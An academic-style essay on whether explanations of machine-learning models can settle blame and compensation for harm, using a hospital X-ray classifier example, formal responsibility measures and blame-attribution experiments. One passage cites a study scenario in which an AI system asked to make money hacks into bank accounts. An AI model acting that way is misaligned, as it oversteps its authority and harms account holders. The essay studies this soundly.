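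A third option is to use what people believe after the harm, which can help when nobody can tell whether a suspected cause made the difference. In an example that Chockler and Halpern take from Glenn Shafer, a farmer's insecticide raises his neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent. The neighbour catches one, which costs him $300. A third of such colds would not have happened without the spraying, so the farmer's blame is 1/3 and his share of the damage is $100. Similarly, if a hospital knew only that a fault had raised the rate of false reports from 4 to 6 per cent, it could assign the fault a blame of 1/3 for each false report, provided the fault never prevented one.

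### Shapley values for parts of a system

*Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) measures responsibility with numbers that do add up. It uses Shapley values, the rule SHAP applies to input features, to divide responsibility for a failed run among parts of a system, which is described as a set of states and the possible moves between them. For each group of states, the method checks whether the system could have met its specification if that group had been free to choose its moves while the other states on the failed run repeated what they did. A state gets credit whenever adding it to a group turns failure into success. States off the failed run can be treated as either helping the group or working against it.

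The same rule can be applied to the classifier's release, with people in place of states. The data team could have prevented the harm alone, but the reviewers only together. In four of the six possible orders of adding the three, the data team's arrival makes the difference, so its share is 2/3, and each reviewer gets 1/6. Other release rules give other results:

| Approval needed from | Degree, data team | Degree, each reviewer | Shapley share, data team | Shapley share, each reviewer |
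|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two reviewers | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Both of two reviewers | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Any one of ten reviewers | 1 | 1/10 | 10/11 | 1/110 |

The shares in each row add up to 1, but the data team's share ranges from 1/3 to 10/11 even though the team did the same thing each time. When there are only two causes, Shapley shares also don't show whether either was enough for the harm or both were needed, because each cause gets 1/2 in both cases. Chockler and Halpern's degree is 1/2 if either was enough and 1 if both were needed.

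Baier and colleagues prefer Shapley values because the older measure considers only the smallest group in which a state matters, so a state that matters in one small group can outrank a state that matters in hundreds of slightly larger groups.

The experiments mostly measured speed. The number of groups doubles with every state added, so checking them all is feasible only up to about 30 states. The new method starts with all the states in one block and splits only the blocks that can make a difference. With a limit of 60 seconds, checking every group finished on two of nine test models, while the new method finished on six. One of those six had 999,002 states, only one of which was responsible, and the new method took under two seconds on it.

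These times do not show whether the values identify the right part, but a case study gives some idea. In a model of a medical laboratory, ten centrifuges test samples for infection, and the laboratory sometimes reports too many clean ones. Of 53 modules and shared actions, only the scheduler and Centrifuge 5 had any responsibility, with 1/2 each. The programming mistake was in Centrifuge 5, which used "at most" instead of "equal to" when checking whether three minutes had passed, and so could stop early. The scheduler got the same value because it could have avoided sending samples to that centrifuge. An engineer would need to check only two places instead of 53, but could not tell from these values which one contains the fault.

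### Counting how much has to change

Chockler and Halpern's formula treats a small change to a variable like a large one. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, propose a version for systems in which software controls a physical machine. They tested it in driving simulators where a neural network steers a car around obstacles. In one crash, removing any one of five obstacles would have changed the outcome, so all five had a degree of 1. The new measure allows obstacles to move, and gives each one

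$$\text{degree}=\frac{1}{1+d}$$

Here *d* is the distance between the original scene and the nearest altered scene in which moving that obstacle, alone or with others, avoids that crash, even if the car hits something else instead. The five obstacles now scored about 0.90, 0.66, 0.55, 0.38 and 0.36. The top three were the ones that reproduced the crash when all the others were removed.

These scores are not directly comparable with the older degrees. If *d* counted the obstacles moved, an obstacle that could avert the crash by being moved alone would score 1/2, whereas the older degrees give it 1. The scores also depend on the unit of distance, so their ranking is more informative than their values.

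Yaacov and colleagues tested the new ranking on 1,500 crashes, 100 on each of 15 types of track, with 10 to 14 obstacles. They used it to guide a search for a minimal set of obstacles that would reproduce each crash. The search consistently needed fewer simulation runs than one guided by the older measure. They also scored how early each ranking covered all the sets that could reproduce a crash. The new ranking did better in 74 of the 75 combinations of track type and number of obstacles, and tied in the remaining one.

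### What the modeller decides

Only the obstacles could be responsible for these crashes, because the model had no other variables that could be causes. A neural network drove the car into an obstacle, but the model includes neither the network's training nor its developers. Leaving them out is reasonable for someone trying to reproduce a crash, but it would be absurd in a dispute about compensation.

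Halpern accepts that there may be no single right model. He considers this an advantage because it focuses the argument on which model represents the world better. But people can only have that argument if they can see the model, and a company accused of harm may write it. The company could treat the markers as background and include only the reviewers. It could also combine the two reviewers into one "review board", which would have a degree of responsibility of 1, whereas each reviewer had 1/2. Combining them would also raise the reviewers' total Shapley share from 1/3 to 1/2 and lower the data team's from 2/3 to 1/2.

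Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave people's intentions and the alternatives they had out of the measure. A reviewer who approved the classifier because radiologists working alone made more mistakes gets the same degree of responsibility as one who approved it so they could go home early.

We must also decide whose omissions to count. Halpern imagines a sick patient whom nobody treats on Monday. One doctor was assigned to him, but any of the hospital's 100 doctors could have given him the medicine. If the model has a variable for each doctor, all 100 failures to treat him are causes. Similarly, anyone at the company with access to the training images could have cropped out the markers.

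The modeller can leave the other 99 doctors out. Alternatively, Halpern suggests ranking situations by how normal they are, and considering only changes that lead to a situation at least as normal as the actual one. Doctors normally treat only the patients assigned to them, so only the assigned doctor's omission is a cause. But this means the investigator must know whose job it was before she calculates anything. She cannot use the calculation to find out whether the data team had a duty to look for markers.

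Halpern admits that the ranking gives the modeller a lot of freedom, since a suitable choice of ranking can make any causal claim false. He looks for limits on that freedom in how often things happen, moral rules and conventions, and law. If a seat belt is weaker than the legal standard and breaks, it can count as a cause of a death. If it meets the standard and breaks under extreme force, we blame the circumstances of the accident. If no standard required anyone to look for markers when the company trained the classifier, and most developers left them in, the same reasoning could remove the data team from the causes altogether, even though its degree of responsibility in the first model was 1.

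## Whether an explanation can settle who is to blame

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame depends on what a person believed or should have believed, and Halpern's ranking of normal situations depends on whose job it was to act. An investigator has to settle both of these questions before she can calculate anything. Philosophers disagree about whether explaining the model would help her, and some think the model is the wrong thing to explain.

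### The responsibility gap

Two traditional conditions for holding someone responsible go back to Aristotle. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, calls them the control condition and the knowledge condition. The person must be the origin of the action and have enough control over it, and she must know what she is doing. Aristotle's list of things a person may be ignorant of includes the instrument she is using, which Coeckelbergh thinks philosophers often overlook.

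In 2004, Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine learns and acts on its own and people have too little control over it to be responsible for what it does. The X-ray classifier seems to fit. Nobody chose the marker's weight of 0.4, and the developers may not have known about it. The hospital bought a product with good test results, and the radiologist who signed the healthy patient's report could not see what the score was based on. It makes no sense to blame the classifier either. One adviser interviewed for *No One to Blame* (2026) doubted there was any point in punishing a machine that nobody can rehabilitate.

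Everyday rules for assigning responsibility don't help much here. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) observes that we typically hold a machine's operator responsible, and sometimes its manufacturer if the machine departs from its specification. The classifier met its contract, so the hospital would be responsible under this rule, even though it had less chance of finding the marker fault than the company did.

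People give two main reasons for wanting to close the gap. One is that people take more care when they expect blame. The other is justice. A patient injured in an earthquake has nobody to resent, but people designed, sold and used the classifier, and the healthy patient may reasonably want one of them to admit a wrong and apologise. This second reason holds only if somebody did wrong, because otherwise nobody owes the patient that apology. If everyone took proper care, the patient has suffered an accident, and blaming someone for it would be unjust.

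Ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for it. The reviewer who approved the classifier without opening any images did not know about the markers, but that was his own fault. There is therefore a gap in responsibility only if everyone who could have prevented the harm was blamelessly ignorant or had no real control.

### Knowing what one is signing

Baum and colleagues want to close the responsibility gap by leaving the final decision to a person who receives the system's advice. They doubt that we can always blame someone involved earlier, such as a developer or buyer. These people often cannot foresee a particular bad output, and if the system is the best that anyone could have built, its makers may have done nothing wrong.

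They also argue that this person needs an explanation of the advice. A person is responsible for an action only under descriptions that she is in a position to know. Someone who switches on a light and electrocutes a neighbour because of a freak wiring fault is responsible for switching on the light but not for the electrocution. Similarly, the radiologist knows that she is signing a report of pneumonia, but not that she is diagnosing an illness from a metal marker. If she had good grounds to trust the classifier, she is not to blame for diagnosing from the marker. An explanation giving +0.4 to the marker and 0 to the lungs would have put her in a position to know that she was doing so.

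Their other argument concerns disagreement. Suppose the radiologist thinks the lungs look clear but is not certain, and the classifier reports pneumonia. She cannot tell whether it has detected clouding too faint for her to see or is wrong. Baum and colleagues therefore consider either choice arbitrary, and they don't think she is responsible for a choice she cannot guide. If the two agree, the advice changes nothing, so on this argument unexplained advice is either pointless or a threat to her responsibility.

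Calling her choice "arbitrary" is too strong if the hospital keeps records. Suppose the classifier was right in 70 of 100 earlier disagreements of this kind. Following it is then a sensible choice with a known risk of about 30 per cent, and she can answer for taking that risk, as doctors do when they prescribe a drug with known side effects. But she cannot tell from the record whether the classifier is wrong about this patient, and the record will mislead her if most of the earlier patients had no marker.

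Baum and colleagues favour "reason explanations", which give the considerations that counted for or against a recommendation, how much each one counted, and which ones only changed how much another counted. A counterfactual may not distinguish these roles. Suppose the radiologist learns that the report would have been "no pneumonia" without the marker. The network might be treating the marker as a sign of illness, which would be a fault. Or it might be using the marker to identify the hospital's scanner and adjust for how pale a healthy lung should look in its images, which might be good practice.

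Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, denies that explanation methods can supply reasons at all. There are two main families of views about explaining a decision by someone's reasons. In the first, the reasons are states or dispositions that led to the decision, including an attitude that something counted in its favour. Graff finds it unclear how anything inside a black-box model could amount to such an attitude. In the second, the explanation shows why the decision seemed worth making from the decision-maker's own perspective, which assumes that she has recognisable concerns and beliefs. A classifier that adds 0.4 for a piece of metal has no such perspective. Graff would describe the outputs of these methods as causal explanations, and warns that talk of reasons may lead people to expect too much of them and rely on them too heavily.

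Baum and colleagues have a partial answer, because they use "reason" for any information that helped determine the output, whether or not the system is aware of anything. Under this definition, much of the dispute is about terminology. In the healthy patient's case, a causal explanation is also all the radiologist needs. She learns that the marker raised the score, and she already knows that metal markers are not a symptom of pneumonia.

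Graff's objection matters more when the feature is unfamiliar. Suppose the explanation is that a fine texture at the base of the left lung raised the score by 0.2. If a colleague had pointed to the texture, the radiologist could ask why it mattered and judge the answer. She can't question the classifier this way, so she would have to rely on its track record.

Timing limits the argument further. McDermid and colleagues distinguish explanations that people receive before, with and after a prediction. Only an explanation that reached the radiologist before she signed could have given her the knowledge that Baum and colleagues require. If an investigator produces one months later, it shows what she had no way of knowing, which supports her excuse. An explanation can therefore make someone fit to take the blame only if they receive it before they act.

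Even an early explanation may not be enough. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), accountability requires understanding suited to the person's responsibility, access to evidence, authority to decide and opportunities to respond. A radiologist who has ten seconds per image and no power to overrule the classifier would meet the knowledge condition but hardly the control condition.

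### What the people affected are owed

Coeckelbergh also thinks explanation matters because responsible people are answerable to those whom their actions affect. If the healthy patient asks why she was given antibiotics and her doctor can say only that the computer reported pneumonia, the doctor has failed her, quite apart from having acted in ignorance.

In Coeckelbergh's account, people have the duty to explain, and a technical explanation is useful if it helps them do so. People rarely list every cause of what they did. They select what the other person wants and needs to know, so a system only has to be transparent enough to help them do that. Coeckelbergh recommends asking the people affected which explanations they want.

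A doctor who is blameless may still owe the patient an answer. An explanation produced after the harm can provide that answer, but it does not identify anyone to blame. If the explanation is that a metal marker raised the patient's score by 0.4, she will probably ask next why nobody noticed.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) objects to explanations of models partly because they often burden the people affected with understanding and challenging a model, and draw attention away from the organisation around it. McDermid and colleagues avoid much of this objection by asking who needs an explanation and for what. Accident investigators want to prevent a recurrence, while lawyers and courts want to determine liability. The people who prepared the training data should be able to explain why they chose the images in it, and developers decide how to balance false alarms against missed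 cases. McDermid and colleagues conclude that explanation methods must be linked to explanations of these human decisions.

*When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025) concludes, more harshly, that post-hoc explanations may suggest hypotheses to researchers but have no ethical value. If a program classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor will take a biopsy, and once she has the result, it makes no ethical difference which edge pattern the program relied on. If nobody can check an output, as when a program picks the best candidate for a job, people need to evaluate the considerations behind it, but Robbins doubts that an explanation method can report them. He compares such a method to an outside committee that sees the applications and the winner, and guesses what the hiring committee was thinking without speaking to it.

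The biopsy argument works only for positive reports. Doctors do not biopsy every mole that a program classifies as harmless, and the ill patient whose clouding was too faint to see went home without further tests. A biopsy also shows only that a report was wrong, not why, and a hospital needs to know why to protect its next patient. An engineer can address the doubt about accuracy by cropping out the marker and running the classifier again to see whether the marker mattered.

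### Justifying a decision instead of explaining it

Some philosophers would give up on explaining these models and ask for a justification instead. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) distinguish two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, whether or not it was a good reason. A normative reason really does count in favour of the act. They think a proper explanation would have to give motivating reasons, which LIME and SHAP cannot give because they only fit a simpler account to a prediction the model has already made.

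A justification needs only normative reasons. Babic and colleagues suggest that a system is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. They compare this to an appeal in the American federal courts, where the appeal judge checks for legal errors and whether the stated reasons are sound, but does not try to discover what motivated the trial judge. Robbins had earlier argued, similarly, in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that people should demand an explanation of a decision itself, not of the process that produced it.

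According to Babic and colleagues, understanding a system is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. Although scientists don't fully understand how paracetamol works, people rely on it because it has been tested and they trust the institutions that approved it. To show that understanding isn't sufficient, Babic and colleagues imagine a simple algorithm that anyone would trust less once they understood it. It allocates donated organs by fair and transparent criteria, except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if she drives a red sports car.

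The sports car example also supports the case for explanation. Few patients drive a sports car, so someone who checked only how the algorithm distributed organs could easily miss the unfair rule. People rightly lose trust in the algorithm because they understand it. Similarly, in the marker example, a hospital whose patients all seem to get good results may believe that it has a justification, when an explanation would show that the results depend on a piece of metal.

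A good reason for using a system also leaves open whether its developers are to blame for its errors. A hospital has a good reason to use a classifier that misjudges five patients in a hundred if radiologists misjudge eight. But if cropping the markers out of the images would have reduced the five to three, the developers may still have been careless in delivering the classifier without doing so.

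### Choices behind the black box

The idea of a responsibility gap rests on the assumption that the relevant people could not have known enough. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, rejects this, arguing that whoever puts a system to use has judged it fit for some purpose and must have had grounds for that judgement. He calls it "malpractice" to apply a learning method to data without asking what it should capture. In his view, calling the effects unforeseeable excuses failures in advance. Likewise, we hold doctors to a standard of care even though they cannot foresee every outcome.

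He adds that what is foreseeable depends on the person. Fake news on social media may have been much more obvious in advance to activists and journalism scholars than to programmers. Similarly, a radiographer could have quickly told the data team that her hospital puts a metal marker in its images.

The developers may not have known what any single weight in the classifier did, but they knew they had tested it only on images from the hospitals that supplied the training data. If they decided to send it elsewhere untested, that knowledge is enough to make them answerable for doing so.

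Companies may also exaggerate how little anyone can know about their systems. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* distinguishes three kinds of opacity, only one of them technical. Organisations refuse scrutiny by claiming that a system is too complex or proprietary, or that disclosure would be risky. These claims are sometimes true, but keeping training records secret does not show that a model is impossible to understand.

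Kroll's argument is better at showing that some organisation is answerable than at identifying a person within it. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) tries to go further by arguing that human intention shapes a machine learning system at every layer, so that we can ask whose intention is responsible for which aspect of its behaviour. But nobody intended the marker's weight. The developers intended the classifier to make few errors on the training images, and the weight was a side effect. To blame them for it, we still have to show that they should have foreseen it.

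Other causes lie outside the company. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, describe an algorithm that predicts which patients will return to hospital and underestimates the risk for certain racial groups. An explanation of the model might correctly show that it relies heavily on each patient's healthcare costs over the past year, but not that members of one group had low costs because they could not afford care. Understanding the predictions requires what the paper calls a socio-structural explanation, which includes the institutions and inequalities that shaped the data.

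In an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, a teacher decides in advance to award exactly one A, and Mary gets it. Saying that she wrote an original and thoughtful exam doesn't fully explain her grade, because several students might have done that. She got the A because her exam was the best and the teacher had allowed only one. The marker's weight similarly depended on which patients the hospital admitted, and perhaps most of them had pneumonia because the hospital took the sickest people from the surrounding clinics.

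A social explanation of a harm can either weaken or strengthen the case for blaming the developer. She may say that inequality, not her model, caused the harm. But that inequality may have been common knowledge among people who study healthcare. If so, it was a reason not to treat low costs as a sign of good health. The explanation shows that there was something to foresee, but not whether the developer should have foreseen it.

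### Which decisions people must be able to explain

Several philosophers hold that hospitals may use an opaque system if it is reliable enough. Part of Buijsman's (2026) reply, in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, is that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions, because in high-risk work people usually decide what to do with its output.

He reviews experiments that show how large the difference can be. In a 2023 study by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. The AI system was right 86 per cent of the time, while people were right 55.5 per cent of the time without it and 53.9 per cent when they saw its answers. Its answers didn't help largely because people kept their own in 72 per cent of disagreements. Other people rely on a system too much. When 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates, those using a system that was 85 per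 cent accurate did worse than those using one that was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they put in less effort.

These experiments show that accuracy is not enough, but they do not show that explanations would provide what is missing. Buijsman accepts that current explanations typically fall short of what their defenders want. His second practical reason for explanation is that people need to know why a decision went wrong to contest it and improve the procedure. Other reasons do not depend on better outcomes. People need explanations to argue their own case, make autonomous choices and share in decisions about themselves.

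Buijsman concludes that people must be able to explain the final decision, even if nobody can explain the model. This allows opaque systems in supporting roles but rules out arrangements in which a system largely makes the decision and a person checks its output. The hospital could, for example, have the radiologist write down her own findings before she sees the classifier's report, and use the report only as a prompt to look again. To explain a diagnosis of pneumonia, she would then have to point to something in the lungs.

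That arrangement would also meet most of what Baum and colleagues ask for, without settling whether models have reasons. The radiologist would know the grounds for her own diagnosis, so she could be responsible for it. But the classifier's report might still lead her to see clouding that is not there, and the hospital would have to check for this.

### Who is to blame and who must pay

So far "responsible" has mostly meant "to blame". *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that when people ask who is accountable for harm caused by an AI system, they confuse the question of who is to blame with the question of who has an obligation to compensate. The paper holds that the two questions require different information and that answering one does not settle the other. For each question, it then examines whether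 a model's opacity prevents us from answering it.

In the X-ray case, someone could be to blame without owing compensation. Suppose a manager knew about the markers and released the classifier anyway, but a radiologist caught the first false report before it reached anyone. The manager deserves blame, but there is no harm to compensate. Or suppose an engineer noticed the markers and kept quiet, and the healthy patient then reacted badly to her antibiotics. The engineer is to blame, but the engineer's employer may well have to pay.

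If a company promised to cover the cost of any false report, it owes the patient money even if the developers took every reasonable care and nobody did wrong. A law could place the same obligation on whoever sells or operates such a system.

| | Who is to blame? | Who must compensate? |
|---|---|---|
| About the harm | Whether the person's conduct created the risk | What the patient lost, and whether the false report led to it |
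| About people | What they knew or should have known, what their duties were, and what else they could have done | Who promised to bear the cost, or to whom the law assigns it |
| What an explanation of the model adds | Evidence of what went wrong inside it | Little under a promise to pay for any false report, more if the patient must prove a defect |

Opacity therefore affects the two questions differently. Under the company's promise, the patient has to show only that the report was false and led to the prescription, and her medical record can establish both without anyone examining how the model works. If the law instead required her to prove a defect, she could lose because no one could explain the model's output. The information missing when assigning blame is mostly about people, and it would still be missing if engineers understood every weight in the model.

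Separating blame from the duty to pay also makes the responsibility gap less alarming, because someone can still have to compensate the patient even if nobody is to blame. She would not get an admission of wrongdoing, but if there was no wrongdoing, compensation and an honest account of what happened may be all that anyone owes her.

### From the marker to the data team

Suppose an investigator has a reliable explanation of the healthy patient's report, which is that the classifier used the marker. She wants to conclude that the data team is to blame for the harm. She needs several further facts:

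| What has to be true | Where she could find out | Does the explanation help? |
|---|---|---|
| The marker changed this patient's report | A second run with the marker cropped out | Yes |
| The team's choice of images gave the marker its weight | Training records, or retraining with the markers masked | Partly, by naming a suspect |
| The team knew of the risk or should have | Messages, research published at the time, what radiographers had told them | A little |
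| Looking for markers was the team's job | Contracts, job descriptions, accepted practice | No |
| The team had a better alternative | Budgets, deadlines, other available images, tests of a repaired classifier | A little |
| The team had no good excuse | Whether anyone warned, overruled or misled them | No |

The third row depends on when the team trained its classifier. Zech and colleagues published their results on pneumonia models in 2018, so a team training in 2026 had plenty of warning, while one in 2016 had less. The explanation helps here because the marker is visible. If the classifier had relied on a pixel pattern that no person can see, it would be much harder to argue that the team should have noticed it in the images.

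Some of Kroll's questions about the design process are useful for judging alternatives. He would have an investigator ask which ones the designers considered, why they rejected them, and whether all of the designs would have led to the bad outcome or only some. Masking the markers would have spared the healthy patient but missed some faint cases, which is clearly worthwhile only in hospitals where most patients with markers are healthy. Whether the team should have masked the markers therefore depends on whether they knew the company would sell to such hospitals.

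A better explanation could not supply the missing facts about who is to blame, because three different histories end with the same images, the same training and the same weight of 0.4. In the first, the team followed the best practice of its day and had no reason to suspect the markers, so nobody is to blame. In the second, the team reported the markers and a manager ordered them to continue, so the manager is mainly to blame. In the third, the team noticed the markers but said nothing because cropping them would have taken a month, so the team is mainly to blame.

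Write *f* with a subscript for the classifier that a given history *h* produces, and *E* for any method that explains a classifier's output on an image *x*. Then

$$f_{h_1}=f_{h_2}=f_{h_3}\quad\Rightarrow\quad E(f_{h_1},x)=E(f_{h_2},x)=E(f_{h_3},x)$$

An explanation method that samples at random may give slightly different results between runs, but the differences don't depend on the history. So no rule that assigns blame from the explanation alone can be right in all three cases. This holds for both local and global explanations, even perfectly faithful ones. To tell the histories apart, the investigator has to read the team's messages and interview the people involved.

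An explanation can do more to clear people of blame than to show that they are to blame, because blaming someone for a particular harm depends on several facts, and the charge fails if any one of them is false. Even if the data team was careless about the markers, that carelessness did not cause the classifier to miss the ill patient who had no marker.

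## How explanations shift blame, and who controls them

An investigator who knew all this would not blame the data team because of an explanation alone. But patients, doctors and jurors read explanations too, and what they read may change whom they blame even if it shouldn't. The company that built the classifier may also be the one providing the explanation, and it could have to pay if people blame its developers.

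### The scapegoat argument

In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations could lead people to blame a machine instead of the humans behind it, even though many people recommend explanations as a way to trace responsibility to those humans. They start from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of blame, in which we blame someone in response to the reasons she acted on. A classifier that reports only "pneumonia" gives no reason. If it adds "because of an opacity in the left lung", it seems to have acted on a reason, and someone who thinks that reason is bad may blame the classifier. An explanation may also make the system look more capable, and people tend to blame whoever had the capacity to prevent a harm.

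The second part of the argument is about the people a system makes decisions about. Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to help a rejected loan applicant contest the decision or do better next time. Lima and colleagues worry that such an explanation will make her seem to understand and control a system she has no control over. A bank might tell her it refused the loan because she lacked collateral. Even if she has no way of getting any, an onlooker may think she knew what to do and failed to do it.

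Developers could take advantage of both mistakes. To distance themselves from a decision, they could stress the system's part in it, a tactic other writers call "agency laundering". They could also stress how much the applicant had been told. It matters if developers escape blame, because they often have the most money to compensate victims and are the ones who could build a safer system. Lima and colleagues think people may misplace blame in these ways even if no developer encourages it.

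All of this depends on how people react to explanations. The paper cites plenty of evidence that people blame machines, but much of it comes from studies that did not compare systems with and without explanations.

### What the experiments found

Three of the four researchers later made that comparison in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), which reports three experiments with 1,153 people in total. In the first, 209 people read about a company whose AI system had rejected a job applicant called Taylor. One group read no explanation, another read that the reason was her lack of experience, and a third read that it was because she was a woman. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame the system, its developer and the company using it deserved.

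The other two experiments, with 406 and 538 people, moved the story to a hospital where an AI system classed an emergency patient as non-critical. In some versions the patient later received medication, and in others the patient died. The researchers pooled the results:

| Change in the story | Blame on the AI system | Blame on its developer | Blame on its user |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary explanation instead of none | No effect | No effect | No effect |
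| A discriminatory explanation | Almost no effect | Largest increase | Smaller increase |
| The patient died | Small increase | Small increase | Largest increase |

Contrary to the 2022 prediction, an ordinary explanation did not lead people to blame the system more or its developer less. Explanations also did not direct blame towards humans, which some may have hoped they would.

The explanations were single sentences in a story, so a heatmap or a long conversation with a chatbot might have a different effect. The first experiment was too small to reliably detect anything less than a medium-sized difference, though the pooled results showed no effect either. Nobody asked how much blame Taylor deserved, so the second part of the argument is untested.

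Participants who justified their ratings by pointing to the machine's own role blamed the developer about a third of a point more than other participants did. This is only a correlation, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the machine served as a scapegoat for the developer.

In *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, participants sorted pictures of mushrooms into edible and poisonous with the help of an AI app, then read about someone who was poisoned after the app made a mistake. In the first of two experiments, explanations reduced the blame that participants put on the AI, which contradicts the prediction more directly. They might have shifted that blame to the user rather than the developers, because a user who has seen an explanation has a better chance of noticing the mistake.

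The prediction assumes that people blame a system more when it resembles an agent, but the evidence for this is mixed. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports that people who perceive a mind in an AI system blame it more. In *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, an adviser gave incorrect medical advice that cost a user money, and whether the adviser was described in human or mechanical terms made no significant difference by itself.

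Lima and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the law might require a system's explanations to include a statement that the system lacks agency. The 2023 experiments give some reason to doubt that this would achieve much. In the third, the researchers told some participants, in one sentence, that the system had learned whom to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. This hardly changed how much control people thought the developer had over it. A one-sentence statement that a system lacks agency may also fail to make it seem less independent.

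### Whether blame is a fixed amount

Blaming a scapegoat protects the guilty only if it reduces the blame on them. Schoenherr and Thomson (2024), in *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame*, asked university students to rate how responsible operators, developers and the AI were for failures of automation. The ratings added up to more than 100 per cent, which they took as a sign that participants were not being wholly rational. That seems harsh, because Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility also add up to more than 1 when several people could each have prevented a harm. The students may have thought that the developer and the operator were both responsible, and that neither's responsibility reduced the other's.

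Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, found instead that blame on one agent lowered blame on the other, whether the other was a human or a machine. Their results concern machines that people see as autonomous actors. Perhaps blaming a machine reduces blame on a person working beside it but not on the company that made it, because people see the machine's mistakes as partly the company's own. That would reconcile the two results, though neither experiment tested it.

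Experiments that leave out the developer cannot show how people would divide blame if the developer were included. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) includes a scenario in which a user asks an AI system to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. Participants could rate only the system and the user, and gave them average blame ratings of 78.4 and 45. People may make finer distinctions when they have the choice. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbots' apologies, many participants distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company.

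### The person nearest the machine

The radiologist who signs the classifier's reports is more likely to become a scapegoat than the classifier. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who bears too much of the responsibility when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash, and the operator similarly protects the system and its builders by absorbing the blame.

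This could happen in medicine. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, patients wanted a physician to be responsible for every decision. Physicians accepted this but pointed out that they do not control how the systems are designed or how they work. One physician wanted developers to share the responsibility but thought it unlikely. The patients' view is also more common in the research literature. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found thirteen papers that kept responsibility with the clinician and only two that drew attention to the growing influence of vendors, developers and others over clinical decisions.

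But people do not always blame the operator. *From Assistance to Autonomy* summarises surveys in which the public mostly held physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often blamed developers and institutions. It also cites experiments in which mock jurors did not judge clinicians more harshly for following AI advice that met the standard of care.

Explanations could make the radiologist's position worse. Baum and colleagues want her to have an explanation before she signs, so that she knows what she is doing. But a company could attach a heatmap to every report just so that it could later say she had been shown the bright spot over the marker. This would be a good argument for the company even if she had no time to study the heatmap and got little use from it.

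In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where people place blame when they cannot assign it to the machine. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in stories about harm involving generative AI, such as a leaked manuscript or deleted business data. Each participant divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the company deploying the system, the user and the system. Of the 190 people whose answers passed the checks, 69 gave the system some fault in at least one story. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

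Three participants gave the same first answer about the leaked manuscript, with 15 per cent for the AI system, but reassigned that share differently:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Second answer, participant A | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

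A gave the system's whole share to the company. B increased everyone's share in roughly the same proportion. C more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the company's.

If the company should take on all of its system's fault, some blame went to the wrong party in 71 of the 97 cases in which people had blamed the system. But this counts B's answer as a problem, even though B's view of how the three compared had not changed. A better measure of shifted blame counts only people who, like C, gave the victim or user more than a proportional increase. That was 26 out of 95, which is still more than a quarter.

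Nguyen and colleagues did not vary explanations, so their experiment cannot show that explanations cause this. It also required the shares to add up to 100, so participants could not give the kind of answer that Schoenherr and Thomson's students gave. The experiment does suggest that blaming a machine can do harm, even when everyone knows a machine cannot pay, because some of the blame may later shift to the victim, who then receives less compensation.

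### Explanations from an interested party

In the 2023 experiments, a discriminatory explanation increased blame on the developer, although the mere presence of an explanation had no effect. Developers can often decide which explanations people see, so a developer whose system discriminates has a motive to choose one that doesn't reveal the discrimination.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two settings. In a cooperative setting, the people who give and receive an explanation want the same thing, as when engineers debug their own model. In an adversarial setting, their interests conflict, as when a bank has to explain a refusal to an applicant who may sue. The same company can move from one setting to the other. It wants to find the marker fault before it sells the X-ray classifier, but it may prefer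 that nobody finds the fault once the healthy patient has reacted badly to her antibiotics.

*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit that families of deceased patients brought against the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023. The families alleged that an algorithm called nH Predict systematically denied necessary care that physicians had approved, and that the company knew of a 90 per cent error rate. Whether or not those claims are true, an insurer facing them would have little reason to volunteer an explanation that helped the families.

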